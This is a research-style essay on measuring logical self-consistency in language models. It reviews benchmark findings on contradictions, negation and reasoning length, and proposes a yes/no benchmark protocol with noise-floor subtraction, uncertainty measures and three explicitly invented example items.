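The simplest way to rule out ignorance is to put every fact in the prompt. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) did this with a fictional map and a family tree. When the prompt gave each place's coordinates, GPT-4o made no errors about which of two places was further east or north. When the prompt gave only each place's position relative to the next, so the model had to add up the steps, GPT-4o's error rate was about 73%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from zero to about 26%, but o4-mini's was at most 3%.

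A lack of facts can't explain these errors, and neither can a bias toward yes or no, because the models had to name directions. Guessing between two directions would give an error rate of about 50%, so GPT-4o's 73% error rate suggests either a systematic mistake, such as reading each step backwards, or replies that the scoring program couldn't use.

On the family tree, o4-mini made errors on 2% of relationships, DeepSeek-R1 on 10% and GPT-4o on 14%. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the same person as a great-grandfather of one relative and a grandmother of another. Lin and colleagues also asked about real dates and places, but those results don't rule out ignorance. GPT-4o's answers were 1% inconsistent on a set of recent dates and 14% on a set of ancient ones, as we would expect if it knew the ancient dates less well.

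*LogiConBench* (2026) uses statements made from randomly chosen words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Its first task gives a list of statements, labels each true or false, and asks whether the labels contradict each other. A model that ignores the content and simply leans toward one answer will have accuracies on consistent and contradictory lists that add up to 100%. These are results for lists of five statements, without examples in the prompt:

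| Model | Right on consistent lists | Right on contradictory lists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 96.6% | 175% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.1% | 93.8% | 128% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 95.1% | 2.4% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 47.4% | 14.9% | 62% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku called almost everything consistent, so its errors don't show how it reasons. GPT-5 clearly told the two kinds of list apart but reported contradictions too often. GPT-4o's sum is well below 100%, which a bias toward one answer can't explain, so it either made systematic mistakes or gave many replies that the scoring program couldn't use.

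The hardest task is to list every combination of true and false labels that avoids a contradiction. GPT-5 got 34% of these lists exactly right, and most other models got less than 1%. The task tests reasoning, but a model can fail it without contradicting itself, because leaving out one combination counts as a failure.

Gu and Chen also gave the models the premises. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of their base questions correctly but scored 60.3% on a stricter measure that covers the logically equivalent versions. The high score on the base questions makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, models answered several linked questions about the same premises. Adding a program that checked whether the answers could all be true together, and repaired them if not, raised a consistency score from 0.56 to 0.94. The premises were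 evidently sufficient, but the models hadn't combined them consistently.

#### Why a large consistency gap can be misleading

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduced ConsistencyBench in 2026, with 1,904 questions in 493 logically linked sets. In a typical contradiction, a model accepts a conditional but rejects its contrapositive. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of 18 models. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7% of sets.

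That gap is about what unrelated errors would produce. The sets have 3.9 questions on average, so if a model answers 83% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get every question right in about 0.83³·⁹, or 48%, of sets. The result is still a problem for anyone who relies on several answers at once, but it doesn't by itself identify a reasoning failure, because independent errors could come from guessing, misreading or faulty inference. Missing knowledge could also play a part, since some of the questions depend on common sense.

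*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* describes a benchmark for finding cases where a model accepts every premise in separate conversations but rejects the conclusion they entail. This pattern is more useful because a model that always says yes or always says no can't produce it if all the questions are worded positively. A model that guesses at random will still produce it one time in eight with two premises, so the experimenter has to repeat the premise questions.

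### Negated questions

Ahn and Yin asked models to list the correct options and also to list the incorrect ones. They then compared the options each model listed as correct with those it did not list as incorrect. Their inconsistency score is zero if the two sets match and 100 if they have nothing in common. GPT-4 averaged 40, and five open models averaged 60 to 80.

The prompts contained all the information needed, but the questions were hard enough that a model might have been guessing. The model listed options instead of answering "yes" or "no", so it could not favor either answer, but a habit of listing only a few options would also create conflicts, because most of the options are incorrect. GPT-4's score fell when the prompt explained that the incorrect options are those other than the correct ones, so some of the inconsistency came from how the model handled the instruction, not from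 the math.

In the benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, 29 models averaged 68% accuracy on questions that began "Does it follow that...?" and 29% on the negated version, "Does it not follow that...?", which was the lowest accuracy in the benchmark. Accuracy on other negated versions, such as "Is it false that...?", was between 49% and 58%.

The premises are in the prompt, so the contradiction isn't due to ignorance, but I doubt that it is mainly a reasoning failure either. Suppose the prompt says that Savir must be at the party and asks, "Does it not follow that Savir is probably at the party?" Many English speakers would say yes, meaning that it does follow, but the answer key lists "no" as correct. If we score the negated questions as though they meant "Does it follow that...?", and allow for the roughly 3% of replies that were neither yes nor no, accuracy is about 68%, the same as on the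 plain version.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 were among the models whose scores dropped the most, by at least 60 points. Each scored about 50% over the plain and negated versions together, as a model would if it gave the same answer to both. The drop to 29% therefore does not meet the one-reading condition.

Questions without a negation are better evidence. On these, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99% of valid inferences but rejected only 65% of invalid ones, such as concluding that something is probable because it might be true. Gemma 4 31B rejected 98% of the invalid ones, so the questions weren't impossible. Sonnet's errors could come from faulty inferences or from a mild bias toward answering yes.

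Even "Does it follow?" can have two readings, because people don't always accept inferences that are valid in formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners* (2026) found that reasoning models matched everyday judgments much less often when those judgments differed from formal validity. In those cases, some of the models' answers would be wrong under an answer key based on everyday usage but correct under one based on logic.

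### Is failing to infer a kind of uncertainty?

Someone can know how to divide and still be unsure whether 91 is prime. Until they try dividing by 7, a probability near 0.5 is reasonable. A model that knows when the tower opened and when the ship sank, but hasn't compared the dates, could be in the same position. On this view, a model's reasoning failure is just uncertainty about what its own knowledge implies.

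If the model contradicts itself only because it is unsure which of the two events came first, its probabilities for the two possible orders should sum to about one, since only one order can be correct. A probability of 0.5 for each order is consistent with uncertainty, but 0.95 for each is not, because doubt about the order can't make both likely.

A model can contradict itself even when it is confident. In the experiment by Li, He and Li, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in about a quarter of the pairs it answered most confidently.

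A confident answer doesn't prove that the model was certain of its premises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers about which of two films came out later were almost unanimous in both orders of the question, although it was uncertain of one release date. This uncertainty showed only when Arcuschin and colleagues asked for that date separately.

Token probabilities are also a poor guide after a model has reasoned. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on.

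A more general problem is that the probabilities we get from a model may not match how it uses information. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, then revealed more measurements and asked again. The new probabilities typically differed by about 24 to 50 percentage points from what the models' other estimates implied under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. For every model except GPT-4o, the extra measurements made the predictions less accurate.

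The models also bet on future events. Even the most consistent model bet on the side it rated more likely at most 79% of the time, although most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. A probability near 0.5 is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that the model hasn't worked out the answer.

The objection is partly right. Some reasoning failures are also uncertainty, in the sense that the model hasn't worked out something it could have. They still differ from ignorance because they call for more reasoning rather than looking something up.

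### Does longer reasoning remove the contradictions?

Many failures of reasoning disappear when a model reasons for longer. When Yu and colleagues turned on thinking in Qwen3-8B, it correctly answered 23 of 32 questions that it had previously failed despite knowing the facts. This suggests that it could combine the facts but hadn't reasoned for long enough before answering. Its failure rate fell to 4% when it had to put events in order, but stayed at 53% when it had to identify which events came after a given one.

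Some of the remaining failures may come from ambiguous questions. One asks which of four events came after the signing of Magna Carta in 1215, and one of the events is "the fall of the Roman Empire". That could mean the fall of the western empire in 476 or of Constantinople in 1453.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of contradictory pairs from 1.84% to 0.04%. Raising the budget to 64,000 tokens increased the number of contradictory pairs from 2 to 12, or 0.25%. The share of questions that the model said at least once it couldn't answer fell from 27% to 6.5%. The extra reasoning sometimes led it to invent a fact when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

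The benefit of step-by-step reasoning also depends on the kind of inference. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that it reduced contradictions in deduction but increased them in abduction (inferring the best explanation for some evidence). On ConsistencyBench, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3 were less consistent than GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning stage.

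There is little evidence on the newest reasoning models. ConsistencyBench includes GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but doesn't apply the premise test. Hasan and colleagues included Opus 4.7 but turned reasoning off wherever they could. The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to the full test, but it covers only models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The low error rates of o4-mini on supplied facts suggest that simple failures become rare in good reasoning models, but confirming this would require the full test.

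### Consistency as a measure of competence in philosophy

The premise test needs known answers, which philosophy often lacks. Caspar Oesterheld suggests that consistency might still help measure competence there, because people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how two answers should relate. For example, evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted. A model should therefore be at least as confident that taking one box is right as it is that the theory is right.

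Oesterheld's preliminary experiment used a simpler kind of consistency. Models rated critiques of arguments in philosophy and similar fields, along with 398 slightly reworded versions. He sampled 20 to 40 ratings for each version and compared the averages. Even if rewording has no effect, two averages will differ a little by chance, so he subtracted the expected contribution of this noise:

squared difference = (x̄ − ȳ)² − (variance of x + variance of y)/n,

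where x and y are the ratings of the two versions and n is the number of samples of each. He then divided by how much the model's ratings varied over the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't look consistent by giving everything nearly the same score.

Across 32 models, the less consistent ones also tended to be worse at ranking the critiques, with a correlation of 0.38. But including one outlier that Oesterheld had removed lowers the correlation to 0.19, which could easily be chance. The correlation may also arise because more capable models are better at both tasks, even if consistency has little to do with philosophical skill.

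Comparing different prompts for one model avoids most of that problem. For GPT-5 Nano, the correlation between consistency and ranking skill was 0.24 across 116 combinations of prompt and temperature, so consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in skill. For Claude 3 Haiku, the correlation was 0.03 across 105 combinations, indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 Nano was one of the most consistent models in the comparison of 32, although models that small are rarely the most competent. Oesterheld hopes that training a model to be consistent would make it think more carefully about philosophy in general, but choosing among random prompts is only a crude substitute for training.

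## How could a yes/no consistency benchmark record uncertainty?

Most consistency benchmarks store a model's answers and count the conflicts. To explain an individual conflict, a benchmark also needs to record the probability the model assigned to each answer, how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated, and whether the question has a single right answer.

### What existing benchmarks record and omit

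In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of future events and tested the forecasts with ten logical checks. One check compares the forecasts for a question and its negation, and another compares the forecasts for a question and a paraphrase of it. Others test rules about several events, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

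Their main score is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a market maker offers the model's probabilities as prices, q₁ for a claim and q₂ for its negation. The trader moves them to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p. Under the market's rules, the trader's total profit is

log(p / q₁) + log(p / (1 − q₂)) if the claim is true, and

log((1 − p) / (1 − q₁)) + log((1 − p) / q₂) if it is false.

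The guaranteed profit is highest when these two amounts are equal, which gives

profit = −2 log(√(q₁(1 − q₂)) + √((1 − q₁)q₂)).

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057, although each pair's sum is 0.1 away from one. The score therefore penalizes errors more heavily when the probabilities are near zero or one.

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On prediction-market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check 58% of the time and the paraphrase check 56% of the time, so negation may have added little to the effect of rewording. Some of the failures may even occur because forecasts vary between identical prompts. The benchmark doesn't measure that variation and allows for noise with a fixed threshold instead.

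On the market questions, models with larger negation errors tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.60. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was −0.36.

Other benchmarks record different parts of what is needed. For example, *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) repeated multiple-choice questions but never reworded them.

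| Benchmark | Changes to the question | Allowance for noise | Measure of uncertainty | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | Paraphrases, negations and eight other checks | Fixed threshold | Stated probability | Removes unclear questions |
| Li and colleagues | Negations and "either Y or Z" | Two runs per question for Jev, and for a subset with Qwen | Token and stated probabilities | Human disagreement on 100 of 160 items |
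| Faghih and colleagues | Paraphrases | Greedy decoding | Spread of answers across paraphrases | Not labeled |
| Pinhanez and colleagues | None | Ten runs at each temperature | Share of matching answers | Not labeled |

None of the four determines whether the model knows the facts a question depends on. The protocol below combines their methods and adds that check.

### Choosing and writing the items

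A researcher could start with 400 yes/no questions, 100 in each of four groups: clear recall, clear inference, ambiguous recall and ambiguous inference. A model needs only one fact to answer a recall question but must combine at least two to answer an inference question. "Did the Dark Ages end before printing reached Europe?" is an ambiguous inference question, because the answer depends on whether the Dark Ages include the late Middle Ages.

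Before any model answers the questions, several informed people should label each one and write down every reasonable reading they can find. The researcher then writes a separate question for each reading, to use in the clarification test. The premise test needs a separate question for each fact that an inference question requires.

Existing datasets need cleaning first. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, used 999 of 3,270 questions from BoolQ, after a language model and one of the researchers flagged questions that were out of date, incomplete or matters of opinion. A benchmark that records uncertainty should keep the matters of opinion and label them as ambiguous.

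Each question needs five paraphrases, making six wordings in total. A good way to check the paraphrases is to use the two filters from Faghih and colleagues, a language model as judge and an entailment test. They required an entailment score of at least 0.75 in both directions, and when people checked the results, agreement was between 92% and 98%. They also rejected any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would hardly test rewording. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote and judged their paraphrases, so it would be better to use a different model as the judge.

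Even a low rate of paraphrasing errors matters when each item has several paraphrases. If 5% of accepted paraphrases change the meaning, and these errors are independent, about 23% of items with five paraphrases will have at least one bad one. People should therefore check every paraphrase involved in a conflict before interpreting the conflict.

Each wording also needs a negated form. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* requires a negated question to be grammatical, to have one meaning and to preserve everything else in the original. "Is it false that...?" usually meets these conditions. It is best to avoid items that already contain a negative. Li and colleagues renamed the labels "yes", "no" and "maybe" in one dataset to avoid asking "Is the label not no?"

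Half the prompts should end with "Answer yes or no" and the other half with "Answer no or yes". Six wordings, each in two forms and two answer orders, make 24 prompts per item.

### What to store

The researcher runs each prompt 20 times, each time in a new conversation, and mixes the prompts so that a change in the service doesn't affect only one wording. For each prompt, the benchmark stores:

- the yes-probability from the first token, if the service provides it and the model answers without reasoning
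- the probability that falls on neither yes nor no
- every sampled answer, including refusals and "it depends"
- the model's stated confidence, from a separate request so that asking for it can't affect the answer
- the exact prompt, model version, hosting service, date, temperature and reasoning setting

The probability a model gives to responses other than "yes" and "no" can change a result. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen gave "yes" and "no" a combined probability below 0.8 on 30% of the questions that asked whether one of two labels applied. The average violation for this type of question fell from 0.34 to 0.28 when the researchers kept only the pairs with a combined probability of at least 0.8.

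A researcher might also run a version that allows "I don't know". Neergaard and colleagues did this with three small models. Phi-4-mini gave that answer 1% of the time, Qwen2.5 10% and DeepSeek-7B 42%. This version should be separate from the yes/no one, because adding an option can change how a model divides its probability between "yes" and "no".

### How many repeats are enough?

Five repeats are too few to show how consistently a model answers an individual question. A model that answers yes 90% of the time will give five yeses in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it will look perfectly stable more often than not. Even a model that answers yes only 55% of the time will give five yeses in a row about 5% of the time. With 20 repeats, a model would have to answer yes about 86% of the time to have the same 5% chance of giving only yeses.

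With 20 repeats and a yes-probability of 0.5, the standard error of the share of yes answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 0.11. The standard error of the difference between two such wordings is 0.16, so their shares must differ by about 0.31 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 100 repeats, a difference of 0.14 is enough. Chance alone would produce differences this large in about 5% of comparisons, so a researcher who compares one pair of wordings on each of 400 items should expect about 20 false alarms.

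Pinhanez and colleagues classified a model as sure of its answer if at least nine of ten runs gave the same answer. They treat this as equivalent to giving that answer 99% of the time, which is too generous, since a model that gives an answer only 80% of the time would pass 38% of the time.

### Subtracting the noise floor

Suppose two wordings have yes-probabilities p₁ and p₂. One run of each will disagree with probability

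p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁).

The noise floor is the average disagreement between two runs of the same wording, which is

p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the excess disagreement, (p₁ − p₂)². It is zero when both wordings have the same yes-probability, even if that probability is close to 0.5.

In the earlier example, a model answers yes in 18 of 20 runs on one wording and 3 of 20 on another. Two runs on different wordings disagree 78% of the time. Two runs on the same wording disagree 19% of the time for the first wording and 27% for the second, or 23% on average, so the excess is 55 percentage points. If the counts are 12 and 9 instead, pairs disagree 51% of the time both between and within wordings, and the excess is about zero.

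As in the entropy split, a negated wording counts as one minus its yes-probability.

Token probabilities also vary slightly between runs. Li and colleagues asked for the probabilities of a statement and its negation twice and estimated the noise floor as the average of

|(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2,

where s₁ and s₂ are the two results for the statement and n₁ and n₂ are those for the negation. The √2 is there because the difference between two noisy measurements varies more than a single measurement does. This floor is for comparison only. Subtracting it from the average violation would not be exact, because the violation is an absolute value.

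### Relating flips to uncertainty

To avoid circularity, the researcher randomly assigns three of the six wordings to measure uncertainty and uses the other three to look for flips. The measure of uncertainty is the average absolute value of the log-odds across the first three wordings, including their negated forms and both answer orders. Averaging the signed values would make a model that gives yes a probability of 0.95 for both a claim and its negation look completely unsure, because the two values would cancel.

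If all 20 answers are yes, the log-odds are infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to both the yes and no counts, which gives ln(20.5 / 0.5), or about 3.7.

The basic plot shows disagreement between wordings and the noise floor as two curves against the size of the log-odds. If models contradict themselves only because they are unsure, the two curves will nearly coincide and both will fall as the log-odds grow. A gap at large log-odds means that the model contradicts itself even when it is confident.

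A logistic regression can then show which kinds of item produce the gap. Each row of data is a pair of runs from the wordings used to look for flips, and the outcome is whether the two answers conflict:

log-odds of a conflict = b₀ + b₁S + b₂A + b₃I + b₄D + W(c₀ + c₁S + c₂A + c₃I + c₄D).

S is the size of the log-odds from the other three wordings. A is 1 for an ambiguous item and 0 for a clear one. I is 1 for inference and 0 for recall. D is the item's difficulty. W is 1 if the two runs used different prompts and 0 if they used the same one. The b terms therefore describe the noise floor, and the c terms describe what changing the prompt adds. The researcher fits the regression separately for paraphrases, negations and answer orders.

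A benchmark can measure an item's difficulty as the share of other models that get it wrong, as in the study by Bao and colleagues. An ambiguous item has no single right answer, so its difficulty has to be calculated from the questions that spell out its readings. This doesn't work for items about contested values, which need a separate analysis without D.

Pairs from the same item aren't independent, so Li and colleagues resampled whole items when they calculated the margin of error. The regression should accompany the plot rather than replace it, because the two use different scales. A rise in conflicts from 2% to 10% is much larger on the regression's log-odds scale than a rise from 40% to 50%.

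### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Flips and the size of the log-odds | Regression | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Most flips near zero, few above the noise floor | b₁ negative, c terms small | The model is also unsure of the fact itself |
| Ambiguity | Flips above the floor at any size, if wordings suggest different readings | c₂ positive | Answers become stable once the reading is clear |
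| Response-form bias | Flips up to the size of the pull, then none | c₀ positive for negations or answer orders | The same pull appears on unrelated items |
| Reasoning failure | Flips above the floor, even at large sizes | c₃ positive | The model gives the premises correctly |

A strong response-form bias also produces confident flips, as Huang's formula shows, but a constant bias is recognizable on the plot because the conflicts cluster at one level of confidence, with none above it. If the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of yes on every prompt, log-odds of 0.5 for a claim and −0.5 for its negation become 2.5 and 1.5, while 1 and −1 become 3 and 1. Both pairs conflict, and each has an average size of 2. Log-odds of 3 and −3 become 5 and −1, which don't conflict and have an average size of 3.

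The plot can't separate ignorance from an ambiguous question whose readings the model weighs equally, so that depends on the follow-up questions.

### Three invented items

The people, places, questions and numbers in these examples are all invented. The questions are:

- Varley: "Was the composer Ines Varley born before 1820?"
- Pelling: "Did the Pelling Bridge open before the Pelling ferry closed?"
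- Tarrow: "Is Tarrow a port?", with the paraphrase "Is Tarrow a port town?"

For the original Varley question, "yes" has a token probability of 0.50, "no" has 0.39 and other tokens have 0.11. Excluding the other tokens, the yes-probability is 0.50 / 0.89, or 0.56. The table gives the yes-probabilities for two wordings of each question and their negations, averaged over both answer orders. The last column shows the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between wordings.

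| Item | Original | Paraphrase | Original negated | Paraphrase negated | Average size of log-odds | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varley | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Pelling | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 2.83 | 0.69 |
| Tarrow | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 2.18 | 0.52 |

For the Varley question, the more probable answer is yes to both the original and its negation, and no to both the paraphrase and its negation. That makes two contradictions, but every probability is close to 0.5 and changes little between wordings. When the researcher asks for Varley's year of birth 20 times, the model gives 14 different years between 1788 and 1851. The question has only one reading, so the different years show that the model doesn't know the answer.

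**The Pelling inconsistency is a reasoning failure.** The model confidently accepts both the claim and its negation. This could be a bias toward yes, so the researcher also asks whether the ferry closed before the bridge opened. The model rejects both that claim and its negation, with yes-probabilities of 0.04 and 0.06, which a bias toward yes can't explain. It seems to answer each negated question as if the words "Is it false that" weren't there.

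Across three wordings of each premise question, the model always answers that the bridge opened in 1931 and the ferry closed in 1947. It also answers "Is it false that...?" correctly on recall items. It can therefore recall the dates and usually handle negation, but it fails when it has to negate a comparison.

**The Tarrow case is undecided.** The model's answers are consistent between each wording and its negation, with probabilities that sum to about 1 (0.93 + 0.09 = 1.02 and 0.12 + 0.86 = 0.98). The conflict is between "port" and "port town". Perhaps the model takes "port" to mean that ships have docked there and "port town" to mean that they still do.

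The researcher tests this by asking about each reading in two wordings. For "Have cargo ships ever docked at Tarrow?" the yes-probabilities are 0.96 and 0.94, which fits the answer to "port". For "Do cargo ships still dock at Tarrow?" they are 0.58 and 0.41. These show uncertainty about whether ships still dock there, so this reading can't explain the model's confident no to "port town". The no may come from a reading that nobody wrote down, such as that a port town gets most of its income from its port. Or the phrase "port town" may itself make the model more likely to answer no. The data can't distinguish these explanations, so the benchmark should record the item as undecided.

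### Which models still provide token probabilities?

Many of the newest commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so researchers can get the full set of measurements only from models whose weights they can download.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to sending Claude requests in OpenAI's format, says that the service ignores requests for token probabilities and for a fixed random seed. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below one. A benchmark can still estimate the model's unaltered yes-probability by asking each question repeatedly at a temperature of one and recording the share of yes answers.

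EvoLink's *GPT All-Model API*, the documentation of a company that resells model access, says that GPT-6.1 Terra provides token probabilities only with reasoning off and that GPT-6 Astra never provides them. OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off for Terra but not for Astra, whose lowest reasoning setting is "low", according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so researchers should test a model before building a benchmark around it.

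Some models provide token probabilities, but possibly not enough of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that several GPT-5 models returned an error when asked for the probabilities of two or more candidate tokens. If the service gives only the chosen token's probability, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 could belong to "No" or to other words such as "The". The share of "Yes" in the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" could then be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the probabilities disappeared when the model had to reply in a fixed JSON format, so it is safer to ask for a plain yes or no.

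Access to token probabilities can also end without warning. Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025) that Google had introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them had worked until that day but now returned an error. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intentional and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return the probabilities. A benchmark that relies on them could therefore lose access to a model's probabilities halfway through a run.

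For models that reason before answering, the share of yes answers over repeated runs is a better measure of uncertainty than the final token's probability, because written reasoning pushes that probability toward zero or one. The benchmark should treat each reasoning setting as a separate model. It should also store the number of reasoning tokens, since a model may not reason on every prompt even when reasoning is on.

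### Cost

The full design has 400 items, 24 prompts per item and 20 runs per prompt, or 192,000 runs per model. If replies average 500 tokens, including reasoning, that is 96 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, this would cost $960, not counting the follow-up questions and stated confidence.

Models that return a probability directly are much cheaper to test. Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for 3,360 calls to Jev, and asking it all ten questions about an item in one request changed its answers no more than repeating a request did. A chatbot would need a separate conversation for each question, because earlier answers in the same conversation could make later ones more consistent. Expensive reasoning models are the main difficulty. Paleka and colleagues used 500 sets of questions per check for most models, but only 50 for OpenAI's o1-preview because of the cost.

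A researcher who wants only averages across the benchmark can run each prompt just twice, which reduces the total to 19,200 runs. The estimate of excess disagreement is then very noisy for each item, but the errors average out over hundreds of items. The researcher could then run 20 or more repeats on the items that need an individual diagnosis.

### Test questions that models have already seen

A model that has memorized a test question may give the same answer every time without being able to work it out, which makes reasoning failures harder to find. It may also fail on paraphrases of the question only because it hasn't seen them before. Pinhanez and colleagues found that models with 50 to 80 billion parameters gave at least nine matching answers on 87% to 99% of questions, far more than most smaller models. They note, however, that larger models are more likely to have seen the benchmark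 in training.

Paleka and colleagues avoided this problem by using events that happened after the models' training data ended. That works for forecasts but not for recall items, because a model can't recall events that hadn't happened yet. For recall, it is better to write new questions about old facts. For inference, the researcher can combine well-known facts that people rarely compare, so that the model is likely to know both facts but not to have seen the comparison.

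Keeping some of the questions private would help detect memorization after the benchmark is published. If a new model is much more stable on the public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for 19 medical questions that also appeared in a public test of Jev. The difference between Jev's and Qwen's violations was about the same on those questions as on the rest, so there was no sign that earlier exposure had given Jev its advantage.
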